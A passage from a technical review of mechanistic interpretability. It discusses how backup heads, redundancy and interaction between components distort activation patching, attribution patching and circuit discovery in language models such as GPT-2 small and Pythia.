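The claim about the backup is right, but the claim about the working cause doesn't always hold. If the backup fully takes over, removing the working cause doesn't change the outcome either. In Mueller's own example, the bottle still shatters when Suzy doesn't throw. The table shows a head that contributes 3 logits to an answer, first with a backup that replaces all of that contribution and then with one that replaces 70%.

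| Component | Direct effect | Total effect when removed alone | Total effect once the other is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working head, full repair | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Its backup | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Working head, 70% repair | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Its backup | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |

When repair is complete, the working head, its backup and an irrelevant head all have the same total effect. Researchers can identify the working head only if they measure its direct effect or if the repair is incomplete. Gong and colleagues also note that standard methods can underestimate both the working head and its backup.

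In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues found the name movers by measuring direct effects. They changed each head's output only along routes to the logits that bypassed all other heads, so the backups never received the altered signal. They then ablated the heads they had found and looked for others. Measuring direct effects first works when the head causing the behavior writes directly to the output. If two earlier heads back each other up and act only through later heads, neither has a direct effect, and a researcher would have to hold the right backup's output fixed before knowing which component is the backup.

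Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a head is if it has a large direct effect but the model compensates perfectly for its removal. The head might be irrelevant, or it might be important but replaceable. Distinguishing between producing an output and being necessary for it resolves most of this question, because the head produced part of the answer but the model could give the same answer without it. McGrath and colleagues raise a similar question about responsibility and suggest approaching it with Halpern's theory.

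Whether the heads made a difference still depends on how coarsely one describes the outcome. The Pythia models normally favored the right name by about 4 to 5 logits. Even with the backups and suppressors held fixed, removing the chosen heads lowered the average margin by only about 1 logit, so the models would usually still have preferred the right name. These heads helped cause the size of the margin but were not decisive for which name came out ahead.

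### Graded effects

An obvious objection to Mueller is that all-or-nothing examples don't apply to neural networks, because effects there come in degrees and removing a redundant component should still have a small effect.

Mueller replies that researchers usually turn degrees of effect back into a yes or no when they draw a circuit, because they leave out every component whose effect falls below a chosen threshold. A component can therefore be left out if a backup hides most of its measured effect. The reply is sound, but its importance depends on how the effects are distributed. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large reduction may leave them above the threshold. They expect mistakes mainly among borderline components and where repair is complete.

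Repair can also be complete, and then a finer scale doesn't help. In Pythia-1B, the ablated heads had contributed 0.80 logits to the right answer, but removing them raised the margin by 0.23. From that measurement alone, a researcher would conclude that the heads worked against the answer. The objection depends on redundancy shrinking an effect without hiding it or reversing its sign, but in this example it reversed the sign.

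### Several causes at once

Backup heads are at least partly cases of preemption. Some evidence of simultaneous overdetermination in large language models has also appeared since 2024, when Mueller noted that such evidence was missing.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and promotes words that start with a vowel after the article "an". The researchers used the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how much ablation changed the model's predictions. On prompts ending in "an", ablating all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, whereas ablating six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. The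 group was also nearly sufficient within its layers. When the researchers kept only these six neurons and four others that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

Shilov and colleagues describe the six neurons as "redundant voting". Removing any one of them did almost no damage, and serious disruption began only after several were removed, so a researcher who ablated neurons one at a time would have missed all six.

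This is the closest known match to the case Mueller was looking for, but it has two other possible explanations. The six neurons might contribute equally to the logits, and each could still look dispensable because the divergence depends on probabilities, as with the two components that favored "Warsaw". The neurons are also in successive layers, so later ones might respond more strongly when an earlier one is missing, which would be self-repair. Measuring each neuron's effect on the logits while holding the other five at their normal outputs would help distinguish these explanations from true overdetermination.

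*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a language model with specially designed MLP layers. Ablating one unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Ablating a block of units together did more damage than the sum of the effects of ablating each unit separately. The paper attributes this to training, which spreads each feature over many units, and recommends removing a feature from all of them at once.

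Other behaviors show no sign of such redundancy. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) studied the components that make language models overstate their confidence in their answers. Removing the ten most important together had a much larger effect than removing any one, but considerably less than the sum of their separate effects. If the components were backups for each other, the joint effect would have exceeded the sum. They behave more like the match and the oxygen, which are both needed for a fire.

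## Activation patching and interaction between components

Unlike ablation, which can only remove a component's signal, activation patching can also supply a missing one. When causes are redundant, the two experiments can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

Activation patching usually uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behavior, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. For example, the model answers "Rome" to the clean prompt "The Colosseum is in" but not to the corrupted prompt "The Louvre is in". Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces one component's output with its output from the corrupted prompt. If "Rome" disappears, the component was necessary. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts a component's output from the clean prompt. If "Rome" appears, that output was sufficient to restore the answer.

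Both experiments detect only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Changing the landmark shows where the model handles landmarks, but not which parts recognize that the sentence is about a location, because those parts do the same thing on both prompts.

### What each direction finds

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to explain why noising and denoising are not symmetric. Two components, A and B, feed an output. In an AND gate the output needs both, in an OR gate either is enough, and in an additive pair each contributes 1. The table gives the output for each combination of clean and corrupted values, followed by how much the output changes when a researcher patches A.

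| Pair | Neither clean | Only A clean | Only B clean | Both clean | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Noising A starts with both components clean and leaves only B clean. Denoising A starts with neither clean and ends with only A clean. The pairs are symmetric, so B's scores are the same as A's. Noising therefore detects both members of an AND gate and neither member of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Leave-one-out retraining and ablation also start from the complete system, so they too miss both members of an OR gate.

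According to Heimersheim and Nanda, AND gates can appear in transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates when a head has a backup. An OR gate needs only a simple nonlinearity. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives one made from a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0:

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

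One active input brings the expression in brackets to 0. A second makes it negative, but the ReLU turns negative values into 0, so the output is still 1. Each direction of patching misses one type of gate, so *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining the two directions to recover complete gates.

Denoising also tends to identify only the last component in a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the combination raises the logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean output already reflects the earlier steps. Denoising the head alone doesn't restore it, because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary.

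### A backup that stayed inactive

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a head and its backup as an OR gate. This describes what happens when heads are removed, but an OR gate has both inputs active in the clean run, whereas a preempted backup is inactive then.

Denoising inserts a component's output from the clean prompt into the corrupted run. If component A was active on the clean prompt and kept component B from acting, B's clean output is inactive, so inserting it changes nothing. Similarly, in the rock-throwing example, if we start from a run where nobody throws, setting "Suzy hits" to its actual value of 1 shatters the bottle, while setting "Billy hits" to its actual value of 0 does not.

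Denoising can therefore distinguish a working cause from its backup, but only if the researcher patches the right variable. No set of removals can make this distinction. Denoising can because it uses a value recorded from the process itself. Inserting Billy's throw instead of his hit would shatter the bottle, since nothing in the new run hits it first. A head's output corresponds to the hit, and its input corresponds to the throw.

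### Splitting an effect into two parts

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, combine the two directions in one equation. Their terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect among the routes it takes. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt, and M the component. The researcher needs four runs:

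- Y(a) is the output on the clean prompt.
- Y(a′) is the output on the corrupted prompt.
- Y(a, M(a′)) is the output after noising M.
- Y(a′, M(a)) is the output after denoising M.

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′). Noising measures the natural indirect effect, NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)). (Some authors use "natural indirect effect" for the denoising quantity.) The gap between them is the interaction:

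INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

So NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction, INT, measures how much M's effect depends on its bypass, which is everything that reaches later layers without going through M. In a transformer, the bypass always includes the residual stream. In the gates, it is just the other component. The four runs for the gates are the four columns of outputs in the table above.

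| Case | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, each component | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR, each component | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Additive pair, each component | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Preemption, working component | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Preemption, inactive backup | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row follows from the argument about Billy. An inactive backup has the same output on both prompts, so all three scores are zero, as they are for an irrelevant component.

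PIE measures a component's effect when everything else is corrupted, so it misses both causes in an AND gate. The word "pure" therefore doesn't mean that PIE is the component's true effect or that INT contaminates it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the interaction as information about how a component works with the rest of the model, and they don't recommend removing it.

The interaction also depends on how the researcher measures the output. For the two components that each add 6 logits to the lead of "Warsaw", it is 9 − 3 − 3 + (−3) = 0 in logits. In probabilities it is 0.9999 − 0.953 − 0.953 + 0.047, or about −0.86, which is close to the −1 of an OR gate.

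### Curvature and the choice of prompts

For inputs of 0 or 1, the expression xy computes AND, and x + y − xy computes OR. The xy term makes the effect of x depend on y, and its coefficient, +1 for AND and −1 for OR, is the interaction. The OR formula also describes what a model learns from two identical examples, one after the other, with a step size of 1, so redundant components and redundant documents have the same mathematical structure in this case.

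Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version for any smooth network:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B is the same difference for the bypass. H̄ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is therefore at most the product of the size of δ_M, the size of δ_B, and the greatest curvature in that region. Heo and colleagues' interaction term for a pair of training examples has the same form, with parameter shifts in place of activation changes.

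The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass doesn't change between prompts, or if later layers just add their effects together. It should also be small when the two prompts are similar. To check this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by NIE and by PIE and compared the rankings.

| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
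| Subject-verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The names change places | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

In the greater-than task, the model must complete a text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that the second year is later. The agreement was even weaker in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL. A ranking of components can therefore depend heavily on a choice that many researchers treat as a technical detail.

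Using similar prompts makes the rankings agree, but it can also hide components. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the names, it still contains a repeated name, so patching the heads that detect repetition has less effect. Ranking by noising then leaves all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26. When the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names, one of those heads ranks second.

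The proof also casts doubt on a common way of testing circuit discovery methods. Because nobody knows the true circuits of most trained models, researchers often use small transformers compiled from programs. These transformers keep each variable in its own part of the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these programs and found no interaction in 99, to within rounding error. A method could do very well on such a benchmark and still fail on networks with redundant parts.

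### Scores for the IOI heads

GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification is a good test because Wang and colleagues had already found its backup heads by ablating whole groups of heads. The table gives scores for seven of the circuit's 26 heads. Each score is the change in the margin between the two names, and the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

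| Head | Role | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| L10H2 | Backup name mover | 0.126 | 0.052 | −0.074 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

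L9H9 ranks as the most important of GPT-2 small's 144 heads by denoising but only twelfth by noising, because the interaction cancels almost nine tenths of its effect. L9H6 drops from second to 142nd because noising it increases the margin. It would rank ninth by the absolute size of the effect, but it would then seem to be a head that harms the task.

The early heads show the opposite pattern. L5H5 helps to detect that a name has occurred before, and L8H6 passes that information on. Restoring either one alone has little effect when the rest of the model is processing three different names. The nine heads that help with this early detection are all in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them, L5H5, is also in the top 26 by denoising.

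Vaidyanathan and colleagues emphasize that noising demotes the four backups that behave most like name movers from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128. But three of those four would still be on a list of the top 26 heads. Omitting L9H6, which normally helps write the answer, is a more serious mistake than demoting these backups.

PIE also varied widely across prompt pairs, with a standard deviation larger than the average for 22 of the 26 heads.

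A large negative interaction doesn't show how much of the gap comes from backups. The negative name movers have to attend to "Mary" in the text, and a corrupted prompt with unrelated names usually doesn't contain it. They can therefore oppose L9H9 fully on the clean prompt but not when researchers denoise L9H9, so some of the −2.281 probably comes from suppression.

### Interactions among several patched heads

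Adding up the scores of single heads doesn't give the effect of patching them together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the effect of noising a set is the sum of its members' NIEs plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more members. For a pair, it is:

cross-interaction = effect of noising both − NIE of A − NIE of B

The cross-interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for an OR gate and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for an AND gate, so its signs are the reverse of those for INT. Redundant components have a negative INT because each matters less while the other is intact. Their cross-interaction is positive because removing one makes the other matter more. A preempting head and its inactive backup also have a cross-interaction of +1, even though the backup's own scores are all zero.

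A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so nobody measures all the terms, but researchers can treat two large groups of heads as if they were two components. Noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the margin by 4.75 logits, while noising all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. The larger intervention lowered the margin less on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the result isn't just an artifact of averaging.

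The other 118 heads explain the difference. Noising them while the circuit is intact lowers the margin by 1.44, so they normally help. But once the circuit has been noised, they shift the output toward the wrong name, and noising them as well raises the margin by 1.08. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52. Dividing 4.75 by 3.68 would give the circuit 129% of the heads' total effect, which makes no sense as a share of a total.

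Cross-interactions also divide the eight heads that Wang and colleagues called backups into different kinds. If a head compensates for the three name movers, noising all of them should increase its effect.

| Backup head | NIE, name movers intact | Cross-interaction with the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| L10H6 | 0.177 | +0.097 |
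| L11H9 | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| L10H2 | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| L11H2 | −0.359 | +0.596 |

L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 behave about the same whether or not the name movers are working. They resemble name movers and have negative INT, but they don't compensate for the name movers in this experiment. Their negative INT must come from interacting with some other part of the model.

In response, L10H2's effect grows sixfold, and L11H2 switches from hurting the task to helping it. Yet their INT scores are only −0.07 and 0.002, close to the zero expected for a backup that is inactive in the clean run. Computing INT for one head at a time is therefore a poor way to detect preempted backups.

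A positive cross-interaction isn't proof of redundancy either. The interaction between L8H6 and the negative name mover L10H7 is +0.63 because removing L8H6 halves the harm L10H7 does, and a reduction in harm counts as a positive change. L10H7's harmful effect partly depends on L8H6, so the two heads aren't substitutes. To interpret the sign, a researcher has to know whether each head helps or hurts.

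Components other than heads can be redundant too. In the greater-than task, ablating the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

Patching components one at a time requires a run of the model for each. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. For noising, the estimate for each component is:

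(corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the output on the clean prompt

Attribution patching approximates activation patching, roughly as influence functions approximate leave-one-out retraining. It assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate all the way to the patched value. Nanda reports in *Attribution Patching* that the approximation is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He adds that it is badly suited to studying how patched components interact, because it considers each change with everything else fixed.

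The straight-line approximation is especially misleading where a response is saturated. An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing a query with that position's key. A softmax then turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1, which set how much the head takes from each position. When one score is much higher than the others, its weight is close to 1 and barely responds to small changes in the scores.

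For example, a lead of 6 over a single rival gives a weight of 0.998. If a patch lowers the lead by 8, to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The slope at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.02, which is 44 times too small.

This kind of saturation is a different problem from redundancy. In the attention example, the gradient fails to predict the large effect that patching would have. In the OR gate x + y − xy with both inputs on, the gradient correctly predicts that noising either input alone has no effect.

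Kramár and colleagues correct attribution patching's estimate for attention by recalculating the attention weights exactly after each change to a query or key, and using the gradient only for the later computation. This takes less computation than two additional runs of the model. In their example with Pythia-12B, the correction removed most of the cases where attribution patching had ranked an important attention component far too low.

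AtP* also addresses cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects, which self-repair can cause. A component that adds 1 logit directly and triggers compensation of −0.9 has a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the compensation by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

AtP* therefore recalculates the gradients once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. When it blocks the layer that compensates, the component's direct contribution of 1 reappears, so the average can't be close to zero. Blocking a layer's gradient is equivalent to holding its output at its clean value, so each calculation resembles a test with one layer as the witness. The correction mattered less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tended to occur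 only on particular prompts.

AtP* still approximates patching one component at a time, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that such patching underestimates the importance of components when later ones compensate for them. Their check for components that AtP* missed has a similar limitation. It patches random subsets of the lower-ranked components and calculates an upper bound on the largest single effect among them, assuming that effects roughly add. If each component has a 1% chance of being in a subset, a subset that contains one member of an OR gate contains the other only 1% of the time, so on average each member appears to have one hundredth of their joint effect.

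### Patches that activate an unused pathway

Noising and its approximations miss causes of a behavior, while denoising can attribute the behavior to a component that played no part in it.

Sometimes a patching result is misleading because of the metric used. If the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, the logit difference in favor of "Mary" might go from 3 on the clean prompt to −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that only stops the model from telling the names apart brings the difference to 0, and so appears to restore half the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's logit as well as the difference between them.

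A less obvious error arises when researchers patch only part of a component. A concept may not correspond to any single neuron, so they look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, and replace only the activation's value along it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output in the desired way when patched. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching such a direction can change the output by activating a dormant pathway, one that the model doesn't normally use.

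For example, a model has to output its input, which is +1 or −1. It contains a component with two neurons, but another route through the model already produces the correct output. Neuron 1 copies the input, but no later layer uses its value. Neuron 2 is always 0, but later layers would add twice any nonzero value to the output. The researcher patches the component from a run with input +1 into a run with input −1.

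| Patch | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Whole component | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Direction that mixes both neurons equally | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The value along the mixed direction depends on the sum of the two neurons, which is −1 in one run and +1 in the other. The patch raises the sum by 2 by adding 1 to each neuron. This turns on neuron 2 and reverses the output, although the component has no effect on the output in ordinary runs. Only the patch connects neuron 1, which differs between the prompts, to neuron 2, which can affect the output.

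Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2 small, in the layer 8 MLP, which isn't part of the IOI circuit. They patched between sentences that differ in whether the repeated name comes first or second. Replacing all of the MLP's activations raised the margin by about 0.4 logits, while replacing only their component along the direction lowered it by about 1.3. Using DAS, they also found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights, which can't have learned anything about names.

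Some people dispute that this is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues discuss an equivalent description, in which the component contains two parts that both carry the information and whose effects normally cancel. On that view, the patch reveals a real mechanism by altering only one of the parts. They think this is unlikely because, they argue, almost every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. The result with random weights is also evidence against it, since it suggests that the direction exists because of the MLP's position rather than what the MLP learned.

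Removing the working head causes a backup head to act, but it does not activate a dormant pathway. The state in the last row of the table never occurs on any input, and removing components does not produce it either.

Other kinds of patching can create unnatural states too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common methods, including DAS, moved activations away from their natural distribution. They also built a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes changes its decision. For one of the two inputs they tried, the decision changed only because the added difference activated a unit that is inactive on every natural input.

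Such departures are harmless if they don't affect later layers, and Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are invalid. They added a term to DAS's training objective that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. This reduced the departures without lowering accuracy, but they warn that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the departures are smaller.

Patching the whole component, as in the second row of the table, is a simpler check. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that patching a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the entire activation that contains it. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. If two parts contribute 3 and −2, the whole contributes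 1, and a search that rewards large effects will choose the part that contributes 3.

On movie reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a DAS direction in the final state of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state did. When they changed only the training objective, to target the effect the model itself produces, most of the excess disappeared across the models and tasks they tested.

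Redundancy limits this check as well. If another part of the model carries the same information, replacing one whole state may change nothing, and any effect of replacing a direction within it will look too large by comparison. Tanyel and Ayvaz partly allow for this by also measuring how much replacing a state adds to the effect of replacing one other region of the same layer. This would reveal a state that has one backup in that layer but would miss one that has two.

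## Circuit completeness when several circuits suffice

Researchers turn scores for single components into a circuit by deciding which parts to keep. Most automated methods choose among edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them by the usual count. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behavior when every other edge carries zero or a value from a corrupted prompt. It is complete if it leaves out nothing that can support the behavior, and minimal if dropping any part would make it unfaithful. When a behavior has a backup, no circuit can meet all three criteria, because a complete circuit must include the backup, and dropping the backup would leave the circuit faithful.

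### What a minimal circuit leaves out

Suppose a behavior has two separate paths, P and Q, and either is enough.

| Circuit | Circuit by itself | Model without the circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | works | works | yes | no | yes |
| Q | works | works | yes | no | yes |
| P and Q | works | fails | yes | yes | no |

A minimal faithful circuit has to drop one path, and the three standards don't determine which.

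The usual test of completeness is to delete the circuit and see whether the behavior disappears. Wang, Variengien and colleagues, who introduced completeness in their IOI study, set a stricter standard. For every set K of components in the circuit, the circuit without K should behave like the whole model without K. If K is empty, this is the test of faithfulness, and if K is the whole circuit, it is the deletion test. There are too many sets in between to check them all, so many researchers use only the deletion test.

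Whether a circuit explains a behavior depends on the question.

| Question | P and Q both active | P active, Q suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| How can the model produce the behavior? | through P or Q | through P or Q |
| How did it produce the behavior this time? | through P and Q | through P |
| What would stop the behavior? | removing P and Q | removing P and Q |

A minimal faithful circuit identifies one set of components that is sufficient for the behavior. If P suppresses Q, a circuit made of Q alone is still faithful because Q takes over when P is removed, even though Q did nothing in the normal run. A complete circuit includes all the components that can contribute to the behavior, including backups. Identifying which components produced the behavior in the normal run requires evidence from that run, which neither standard provides.

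### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) work out which edges a circuit needs to be faithful and which it needs to be complete. They treat a component as an AND, OR or additive ("ADDER") gate that combines the edges entering it. As with whole components, noising can miss OR edges and denoising can miss AND edges. The table gives the smallest sets of edges that meet each standard, with completeness judged by the deletion test.

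| Gate | Smallest faithful circuit | Smallest complete circuit |
|---|---|---|
| AND | all edges | any one edge |
| OR | any one edge | all edges |
| ADDER | all edges | all edges |

A circuit that passes only the deletion test can also leave out causes. For example, a circuit that includes only one input edge of an AND gate passes because deleting that edge disables the gate, but that edge cannot activate the gate by itself.

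The search determines which edge of an OR gate, if any, ends up in a circuit. ACDC, a widely used method, tries removing edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. Removing the first edge of an OR gate has no effect, so ACDC discards it. The second edge then matters, so ACDC keeps it. If the first edge belongs to the working path and the second to its backup, ACDC discards the path that produced the behavior. Edge Pruning, which learns an on-off setting for every edge at once, also keeps one OR edge, and which one it keeps depends on the settings' starting values. Edge attribution patching (EAP) finds neither OR edge, so its circuits may not even be faithful.

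Chen and colleagues propose running each search with both noising and denoising. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. To build a single circuit, they combine the scores from the two searches.

They tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Deleting a combined circuit damaged the behavior more than deleting a noising circuit of the same size, especially with EAP. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and more faithful with EAP. They also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, two combined circuits differed on average by about 90 fewer edges than two noising circuits with Edge Pruning, and 22 fewer with ACDC.

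The gates also fit what was already known about the IOI heads. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For instance, an induction head needed input both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that attend to the previous word. OR gates usually joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.

These results don't show how common each gate is, because the proportions depend on the method. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while Edge Pruning found mostly ADDER edges. The proportions also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. The method misclassifies ADDER edges as AND edges if the denoising circuit is too small, and as OR edges if it is too large. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits about equal in size. But if the sizes are exactly equal, each circuit has the same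 number of edges that the other lacks, so the method would find equal numbers of AND and OR edges in any model.

### Components that fit none of the gates

Chen and colleagues state that AND, OR and ADDER gates can represent any circuit, but real components are probably more varied. None of the three gates includes NOT, which is needed to describe a backup that acts only when another head is inactive.

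A component can also behave partly like an OR gate and partly like an ADDER gate. If its output is x + y − 0.5xy, each input adds 1 by itself but only 0.5 when the other is present. The inputs are partly redundant, and whether the method labels them OR or ADDER depends on its threshold for counting an effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) measured all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons chosen for their effect on a model's answer, and found a similar pattern. The combined effect grew smoothly as more neurons were included and was typically about 80% of the sum of their separate effects.

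In other groups, performance drops only when enough components are removed. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, identified three edges in GPT-2 small that matter for IOI. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Accuracy measures only which name scored higher, so additive effects on the margin may explain part of this pattern. If any two of the three edges really are enough, however, testing edges one at a time would miss all three, because removing one from the full set changes nothing and neither does restoring one when all three are missing.

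### Different circuits for one behavior

If several circuits are faithful, a search that returns only one gives a false impression of uniqueness. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In this network, 85 circuits reproduced the output perfectly, and each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. As the hidden layers were widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell when a network learned several tasks at once. Many of these circuits may overlap heavily, so the XOR network did not necessarily have 85 separate mechanisms.

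Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for alternative circuits, with a penalty for reusing edges from circuits they had already found. Two of the resulting IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each gave the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either circuit. After 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

The study concludes that the model contains several distinct mechanisms, all active in normal operation. However, the 11 edges the circuits share were enough for over 90% accuracy. Circuits can therefore overlap very little and still share edges that are sufficient for most of their accuracy.

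The smallest circuit in the study also shows that a mechanism can be sufficient to produce an answer without being the one the model normally uses. It has only the three edges described above, which run from the input through the first MLP and head 7 in layer 10 to the output, and it was right 86.7% of the time. In the full model, that head is a negative name mover, which works against the right answer. The small circuit leaves out the edges that control where the head attends. The circuit may succeed because the head then attends to all the words about equally and lowers the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary".

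### Several mechanisms or several descriptions

Two circuits are separate redundant mechanisms if each works alone, the behavior survives the removal of either one, and it fails when both are removed. The two large IOI circuits meet the first condition but not the second. Removing either one from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, close to chance, even though nearly all of the other circuit's edges remained. Either both circuits depend on the edges they share, or the rest of the model interferes when one circuit is missing. In both cases, unlike P and Q, the circuits do not act as backups for each other.

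In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their main task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to predict D. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, using four sets of prompts that differed in word frequency and a fifth with a natural mixture. Three runs for each combination of model and prompt set gave 75 circuits.

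In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits typically shared less than 40% of their combined edges. Circuits for the same word frequency overlapped slightly more than circuits for different frequencies. But edges that ACDC selected for only one set of prompts improved accuracy almost as much on the other sets, so the difference in overlap may not mean that the model handles rare and common words differently. In all the models above 70 million parameters, the edges selected for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between the circuits' edges and their function "phantom specialization". When several edges could serve the same function, small differences between prompts can determine which of them ACDC keeps.

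To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules shared only about 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

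Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits differ: the search may be unstable, several small circuits may capture the same computation, or the model may have independent pathways. Their results directly support the first two and are compatible with the third, but they say that only targeted ablation of several circuits could establish the third.

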